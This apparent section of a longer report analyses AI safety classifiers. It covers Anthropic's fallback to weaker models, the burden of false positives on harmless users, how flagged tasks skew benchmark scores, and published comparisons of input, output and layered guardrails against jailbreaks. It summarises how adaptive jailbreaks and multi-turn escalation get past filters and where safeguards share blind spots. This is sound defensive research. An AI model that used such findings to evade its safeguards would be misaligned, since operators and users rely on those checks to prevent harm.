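Differences in capability are part of the answer. In the Bayesian rule, the threshold depends on k, which is how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong block, and k is lower for a model that can do less damage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* follows this logic. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. But some of the gain on Opus 5 probably came from better design, and Fable 5.1 got more precise cyber safeguards about five weeks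 later.

### How context prolongs a flag

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory, search results and content from connected services. An accountant who asks for a summary of a shared folder could set off the cyber classifier if a colleague had left a security audit in it. The accountant would have typed nothing suspicious and might not know which document caused the flag.

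A flag also affects later requests. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same flag again, because the classifier rereads the original request each time. With the decaying session score described earlier, a suspicious message lost half its weight in about seven turns. Text in the conversation history doesn't decay, so it can affect the classifier just as strongly an hour later.

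Keeping the rest of a conversation on the weaker model after a flag makes a small error rate much more disruptive. Suppose each request in a 30-request conversation has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, and the user never switches back. The weaker model then answers 7.4% of all requests, and 14% of conversations end on it. If only the flagged requests went to the weaker model, it would answer 0.5% of all requests.

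Starting a new chat may not prevent another flag, because the classifier will process the flagged text again if it is in a file the user needs or in the model's memory of earlier chats.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that resending a blocked request from their own software produces another block, and advises them to keep the rest of the conversation on the weaker fallback model. When several AI agents share a job, only the agent that received the flag moves to the fallback model. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the text already delivered stays, and the fallback model can continue from it.

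For developers, fallback happens only if their software requests it on each call. Otherwise, a flagged request is refused. The same harmless question could therefore be answered by Opus in Anthropic's own app but be refused in an app built on Fable 5 that doesn't request fallback.

### Why fallback justifies a stricter threshold

A wrong fallback usually costs a user less than a wrong refusal, since the user still gets an answer. Let d be the cost of a wrong fallback when a wrong refusal costs 1, and let m be the share of the harm that an attacker could still do with the weaker model. Falling back is then better than answering normally when:

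odds of harm > d / (k × (1 − m))

With refusals and k = 50, the cutoff was a 2% probability of harm. If a fallback is a fifth as bad as a refusal and the weaker model is harmless (d = 0.2, m = 0), the cutoff drops to 0.4%. If the weaker model could still do half the damage, the cutoff would be 0.8%.

In the low-risk tier of the worked example, the lower cutoff reduces the output threshold from 3.27 to 2.73, so the scanner catches 59 of the 97 harmful answers instead of 38. It also downgrades about 3,080 harmless answers, whereas the refusing version blocked 529. Each downgrade burdens the user a fifth as much as a refusal, but there are nearly six times as many, so the total burden on harmless users rises by about 16%.

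The value of d also varies between users. Almost any recent model can tell someone what a prion is, but a fallback may be nearly as bad as a refusal for a scientist who chose Fable 5 because other models couldn't manage a difficult analysis. Using a single average for d will make the check too strict for the people it flags most often.

How much a user loses in a fallback also depends on the gap between the two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes that model as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price, so many users lost little by falling back to it. The gap has grown with later Fable models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 29.0% for Opus 5, 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Yet according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, biology flags still go to Opus 5 and cyber flags to the older Opus 4.8.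 The formula gives a reason to loosen the threshold as the gap in ordinary ability grows, but to tighten it as the gap in dangerous ability grows.

For biology, the value of k probably matters most. If helping with a biological weapon were 100,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, a fallback would be justified even if the probability of harm were only one in 500,000. Few questions about laboratory work could be considered safer than that, which may explain why Anthropic blocked nearly all such questions at first. But nobody can measure k for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a high enough value would justify blocking almost anything.

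### Testing a model that sometimes hands over its work

Fallback makes independent tests hard to interpret because some of the answers come from a different model. Evaluators can include those answers, which measures what a user gets from the service. They can count flagged tasks as failures, which lowers the model's score because of its safeguards. They can also leave out the flagged tasks, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set.

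How flagged questions are scored can greatly change a model's benchmark result. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives two scores from the testing firm Vals AI for Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The model scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted them as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

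The GPQA scores also give a rough estimate of the false-positive rate at launch. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. If both scores come from the same run, the classifiers flagged at least 38% of the questions. These are exam questions with no harmful purpose, so nearly all the flags were false positives from the user's point of view. The estimate applies only to difficult science questions and predates the August rewrite.

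On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks it handed over. Opus 4.8 by itself scored 15.8% on the test. Since Fable 5 handed over 35% of tasks, the combined score should be about 21%, but the published score is 22.0%, so the published figures may not all cover the same tasks.

Poor record-keeping can make the confusion worse. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refused task usually scores zero, so it looks the same as a genuine failure. The software can record which model produced each answer, or stop with an error at a refusal. But when the weaker model answers, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which kind of classifier caused the fallback.

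Anthropic can make a cleaner comparison because it has the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the next versions scored 75.3% and 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Most outsiders can't repeat the comparison because only vetted organisations can use the Mythos models. Scores measured with safeguards on can also become outdated when Anthropic retrains a classifier.

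### What a flagged user can do

A flagged user's quickest remedy is to edit the message that caused the flag, so that its text doesn't set off the classifier again. This works if a question was badly phrased, but not if the classifier flagged a harmless request because of its subject. Editing also helps attackers, who can reword a request until it passes.

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for them when a biology, distillation or model-development classifier caused the block, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It chose these categories because it considered their false-positive rates the lowest, though it didn't publish the rates. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked may now pay for both that request and a weaker model's answer, minus a credit for part of the cost of switching models.

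Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation and lets them edit. ClaudeDevs explains in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that users can report a mistake through the feedback tools in Anthropic's apps, and developers can file an appeal. Reports help Anthropic retrain its classifiers, but retraining may come too late for someone who needed an answer that day. Reports also overrepresent users who are persistent enough to complain.

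Account trust signals could spare users from having to appeal every flag. Anthropic says it uses a range of them to try to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5. It doesn't list the signals or their weights, so users can't tell whether past flags are making new ones more likely, or how to correct their record.

Verification gives the operator stronger evidence. Suppose a request has a 5% chance of being harmful when it comes from an unknown user, and verification lowers the odds by a factor of 100. The probability falls to about 0.05%, far below the 2% cutoff for k = 50, so the operator can answer it normally. The operator still has to guard against stolen accounts and dishonest staff.

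Anthropic runs separate programmes for security professionals and life scientists. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described reduced safeguards for vetted defenders on its Opus and Sonnet models, with access to Mythos to follow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion on 6 October to three levels of access, including Mythos 5.1. The life sciences programme removes restrictions on professional research but keeps the other safeguards. OpenAI has a similar security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release a powerful model through that programme to only a small set of companies.

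These programmes are probably the best option for professionals whose work will always resemble misuse, because a classifier cannot infer a laboratory's credentials from a question about a virus. But they favour people with an employer who can vouch for them. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign laboratory may ask the same harmless questions and have no practical way to qualify.

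## Linked layers compared with single-stage guardrails

Most results so far come from different models, prompts and thresholds, so an operator can't choose a design by comparing the published figures. Two checks usually catch more attacks than one, but sometimes only because they block more content overall, including harmless content.

### What a fair comparison needs

In the earlier example, adding an input check to an output scanner raised recall from 80% to 94%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.99%. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the scanner's threshold to reach the same false-positive rate without the input check would raise recall to 87%. Under that assumption, half of the gain in recall came from tolerating more false positives.

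Comparisons also need to test the designs on the same traffic and with the same model. If a model refuses nearly every attack, an output scanner has few harmful answers to catch, so the same scanner can appear much more useful in one test than in another.

Even within one test, two output checks may be scored on different cases. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that checks both the model's input and its output, and scores the output check only on jailbreaks that the input check missed. AutoDefense, an output-only system in the same test, detected a higher share of attacks at the output, but its score included attacks that an input check would have stopped.

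A fair comparison of linked layers and single-stage guardrails allows attackers the same number of attempts against each. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. With 15 attempts per request, 83% succeeded, and with 80 attempts, 98% did. A defence tested with 15 attempts could therefore look better than an equally good one tested with 80.

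A comparison should choose thresholds on one set of prompts and test them on another, because the tiered gate built on Jev lost its small advantage over an input gate on held-out prompts. The attackers should know which defenses are in place and adapt to them. The comparison should also report compute use and delay, because a design that adds ten seconds to every answer may be unusable even if it filters well.

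### Ten jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues tested published jailbreaks against a whole pipeline instead of an unprotected model. They gathered 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten jailbreak methods, ranging from automatically optimised text to gradual escalation over several turns. The targets were five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, so the results are more informative about the filters than about current models.

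The six filters were OpenAI's Moderation API, the original Llama Guard, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acting as judge, and three specialised detectors. Meta's Prompt Guard is designed to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. InjecGuard has a similar purpose but is designed to raise fewer false alarms. GradSafe examines a model's gradients, which show how its parameters would change in training, and works only on prompts. The other five filters were each used to check both inputs and outputs.

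The table averages the published results for nine attacks on one of the open models, Qwen2.5-7B, giving each attack equal weight. The last column comes from a separate test on prompts without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Attacks flagged at input | Attacks flagged at output | Attacks that passed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 64% | 44% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 80% | 54% | 11% | 6% |
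| Prompt Guard | Over 99% | 36% | Under 1% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 54% | 43% | 33% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 59% | Not applicable | 40% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 76% | 1% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues counted every answer, including refusals, which a good output scanner should pass. The lower output figures therefore don't mean that the filters were worse at judging answers. An attack can also pass both checks without working, because the model may refuse it. One attack on Llama 2 succeeded only 17% of the time with no filter, yet 57% of its attempts passed the OpenAI filter at both stages.

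Checking the output as well as the input caught more attacks, but not as many as it would have if the two stages had made unrelated mistakes. Llama Guard missed 20% of the attacks at the input, and adding the output check reduced that to 11%. If the errors at the two stages had been independent within each attack, it would have missed 8%. The OpenAI filter's miss rate fell from 36% to 28%, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to 23%. Using the same filter at both stages may partly explain the shortfall, since it is likely to miss the same kinds of attacks each time.

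The false positives included requests for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Physical harm was the most common category. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic because each resembles a harmful one. The published rates aren't broken down by stage, so they don't show how many more harmless users an operator would block by adding the output check, which is the figure needed to compare one stage with two fairly.

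Some of the published numbers also conflict. On Mistral-7B, Prompt Guard reportedly flagged every prompt from one attack, yet 57% passed. GradSafe's false-positive rate appears to be about 2% in a chart but is 12% in the results table. The broad differences between filters are more reliable than any single figure.

Xin and colleagues conclude that most detectors add little overhead. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per sample for both checks, the OpenAI filter 0.455 seconds, o3 7.22 seconds and GradSafe 40.67 seconds. The paper's text gives some of these figures in milliseconds, but seconds is probably correct, since a reasoning model is unlikely to complete both checks in seven milliseconds. o3 best combined high recall with a tolerable false-positive rate, but it was too slow for many chat services and cost $0.0096 per sample, or $9,600 for a million exchanges.

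### Why "at least one filter" overstates protection

For nearly every jailbreak technique, Xin and colleagues found at least one filter that could detect it. This is good evidence that the attacks leave detectable traces. But the finding depends on choosing the best filter for each attack afterwards, whereas an operator has to choose one or two filters before knowing which attack will come.

Detection can depend heavily on the choice of filter. Among successful runs of one disguise-based attack on Mistral-7B, GradSafe flagged about 2% of the prompts, the OpenAI filter 38% and o3 98%. An operator relying on GradSafe would miss nearly all of these prompts, even though another filter can catch them.

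Prompt Guard weakens the finding further because it flagged every harmless prompt in the test, and a filter that flags everything will catch every attack. If an operator left it out and blocked whenever any of the other five filters fired, the combined false-positive rate on these harmless prompts would be between 14% and 43%, depending on how much the filters' errors overlapped. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 36%.

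The main results also come from attackers who ignored the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues let one automated attack take the OpenAI filter into account. Its success rate against Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. They interpret this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, but the extra effort was small, since the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The experiment covers one attack and one filter, and a stronger filter might protect better, but it shows that tests using attacks that ignore the filter can greatly overstate protection.

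### The same guard before and after the answer

The survey by Wang and colleagues compares input and output checks more directly. They tested three guards in both roles: Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each guard read only the prompt when used as an input check, and both the prompt and the answer when used as an output check.

They judged each guard on security (the success rate of nine kinds of attack), efficiency (added delay and graphics memory) and utility (the false-positive rate on harmless prompts). The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and OR-Bench, a set of requests that only look harmful.

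On Llama-3-8B, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average without a guard. Moving the guard made little difference:

| Guard | Attack success, prompt check | Attack success, answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

But these averages were measured at different false-positive rates. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the answer. The other two guards' rates also fell when they read the answer. An operator willing to accept the higher rate could make the answer check stricter, and it would probably then stop more attacks than the prompt check.

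One adaptive multi-turn attack also dominates the averages. With that attack excluded, GuardReasoner's prompt check lowered the average success rate from 15% to under 4%. The attack itself succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and more than 90% of the time against nearly every guard. Those included the guards that read the conversation, so giving a guard more context doesn't ensure that it will recognise an escalating conversation.

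Wang and colleagues rank guardrails by averaging five scores with equal weight. Prompt Guard comes first because it is fast and uses almost no memory, even though it let through at least 94% of the prompts in five of the nine attacks. GuardReasoner's answer check comes eleventh of thirteen, but would come first if the ranking left out delay and memory. A company running its own small server and a laboratory worried about weapons should weight these scores very differently, so a single ranking is of limited use to either.

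Prompt Guard's results also show how much a test's settings can matter. It had one of the lower false-positive rates in this survey but flagged everything in the test by Xin and colleagues. Prompt Guard has separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions, so the two teams may have counted different labels as a flag.

### A security vendor's test of commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports input and output results separately for three unnamed commercial platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding gaps. Unit 42 finished the tests in March 2025, and the platforms may have changed since.

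The team used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier tests, with every filter at its strictest setting. All three platforms ran the same underlying model.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmful answers blocked at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 of 14 |

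Platform 3 had the highest input recall, but it blocked about 20 times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2 to catch two more jailbreaks. Platform 1 appears weakest, but it might do much better if its filter were adjusted to match Platform 2's false-positive rate. Using the strictest setting on every platform doesn't make their thresholds comparable. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, so its false-positive rate would be much lower on traffic with less mathematics.

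The last column comes from a run with the input filters off. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks by itself, leaving 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. They caught between 57% and 93% of these, though 14 cases are too few to rank the platforms. In Unit 42's main results, which don't set refusals aside, the output filters look almost useless because they blocked at most two responses to jailbreaks. Some of the report's other counts are inconsistent. For example, it lists 51 missed jailbreaks for Platform 1, but the platform's blocking figure implies 58.

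### Tests of combined layers

Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks, alone and in combination. No defence was best everywhere, but some combinations greatly reduced attack success with little harm to the model's answers. When they combined guards, any one guard could block, so their results support independent layers, but they did not test linked ones. They chose the combinations partly by answer quality on ordinary instructions, which may not reveal false positives on sensitive subjects. They tested only single-message attacks.

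A second layer adds less when both layers fail on the same prompts. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks pass both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%, using the earlier correction for correlated checks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether real safeguards fail independently. They built a stack of seven around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, two probes and a filter for unlikely text. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation measurably different from that baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to get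 answered whatever the defence. The study gives no support to the usual assumption that safeguards have different blind spots, though it doesn't prove that they share them.

The guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it only to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. The ranking of layers depends on the attacker, however, since a second kind of attack with a thirtieth of the computing budget got past the guard model 19% of the time.

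The assembled stack had a false-refusal rate of 83%, higher than the 60% estimated from tests of the individual layers. The team had set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions in one collection, but that limit didn't hold for other harmless prompts. Operators therefore have to measure the whole pipeline's false positives on their own traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite work in which adaptive attackers defeated a complete layered pipeline.

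For some tasks, one check is enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. A filter that searched each answer for the known secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter had a short, fixed list to look for, and it worked the same way whether or not an attack had persuaded the model. Nobody can list every dangerous answer about chemistry in advance, so this result doesn't apply to harmful content in general.

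### The four designs side by side

No published study appears to compare all four designs on the same traffic at the same false-positive rate. The table therefore draws on separate tests, and cells marked "argued" are based only on reasoning.

| | Single input check | Single output check | Independent layers | Linked layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 53–92% of jailbreaks on three platforms (measured) | 57–93% of 14 harmful answers on the same platforms (measured) | Higher than one layer, but lower than independent errors would give (measured) | Slightly above an input check when tuned, equal on held-out prompts (measured) |
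| False positives | Over 10% on borderline prompts for WildGuard (measured) | Under 5% for WildGuard on the same prompts (measured) | Accumulate across layers (measured) | Fewer at equal recall, but concentrated on risky subjects (argued) |
| Delay | Small for simple classifiers (measured) | Longer than for the same guard on prompts (measured) | Both delays, unless checks overlap with generation (argued) | Short for most users, longer for those under review (argued) |
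| Cost | One check, and blocked prompts skip the main model (argued) | One check, plus the cost of answers later blocked (argued) | Two checks on most traffic (argued) | Far below a strong classifier on all traffic, in cascades (measured) |
| Ease of audit | One score and one threshold (argued) | One score and one threshold (argued) | Two verdicts that an auditor can test separately (argued) | Needs both scores and the rule linking them (argued) |
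| One layer fails | Only the model's refusals remain (argued) | Only the model's refusals remain (argued) | The other layer works as before (argued) | An input error can also weaken the output check (argued) |

The recall entry for linked layers comes from the tiered gate built on Jev. Attacks succeeded at a lower rate against Anthropic's exchange classifier than against separate classifiers, but the counts were small and the two systems guarded different models.

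Delay depends heavily on the first check, because every user waits for it unless it runs alongside the main model. *GuardrailAgent* reports average delays of 6.8 seconds for its input check and 3.6 seconds for its output check, or 10.4 seconds when one runs after the other. If a linked version ran the output check on only 10% of answers, the average would fall to about 7.2 seconds, which is still too slow for most conversations. If the input check took only 0.03 seconds, the average would be about 0.4 seconds, although one user in ten would still wait more than 3.5 seconds.

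An operator can also hide some delay by scoring the answer as the model writes it. Wang and colleagues found that some input checks made responses to attacks faster overall, because a blocked prompt needs no answer. Harmless users, who send most of the traffic, don't get this speedup.

Linked layers are harder to audit because the same answer can pass for one user and fail for another. To explain a block, the operator needs the input score, the output score, the threshold applied and the versions of both classifiers. If session or account risk set the threshold, the auditor also needs the risk record as it stood at the time. Keeping that record makes decisions reproducible but means storing sensitive information for longer. Guards that explain their verdicts could help a reviewer, but Wang and colleagues warn that explanations can introduce reasoning errors and give attackers something new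 to exploit.

Testing also takes more work. If an output scanner has one fixed threshold, an auditor can test it on a single set of answers. With three input tiers, the auditor needs enough harmless and harmful cases in each tier, and has to repeat the test when either classifier changes. A new input classifier that moves more prompts into the high-risk tier will increase the number of blocked answers even if the output scanner is unchanged.

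The operator must also decide what happens if the input classifier stops responding. In the earlier worked example, treating every prompt as high-risk would block 12% of all harmless answers, while treating every prompt as low-risk would catch only 40% of harmful ones. The operator could instead have the pipeline switch automatically to a single threshold tuned for all traffic, so that it works as an ordinary output check during the outage.
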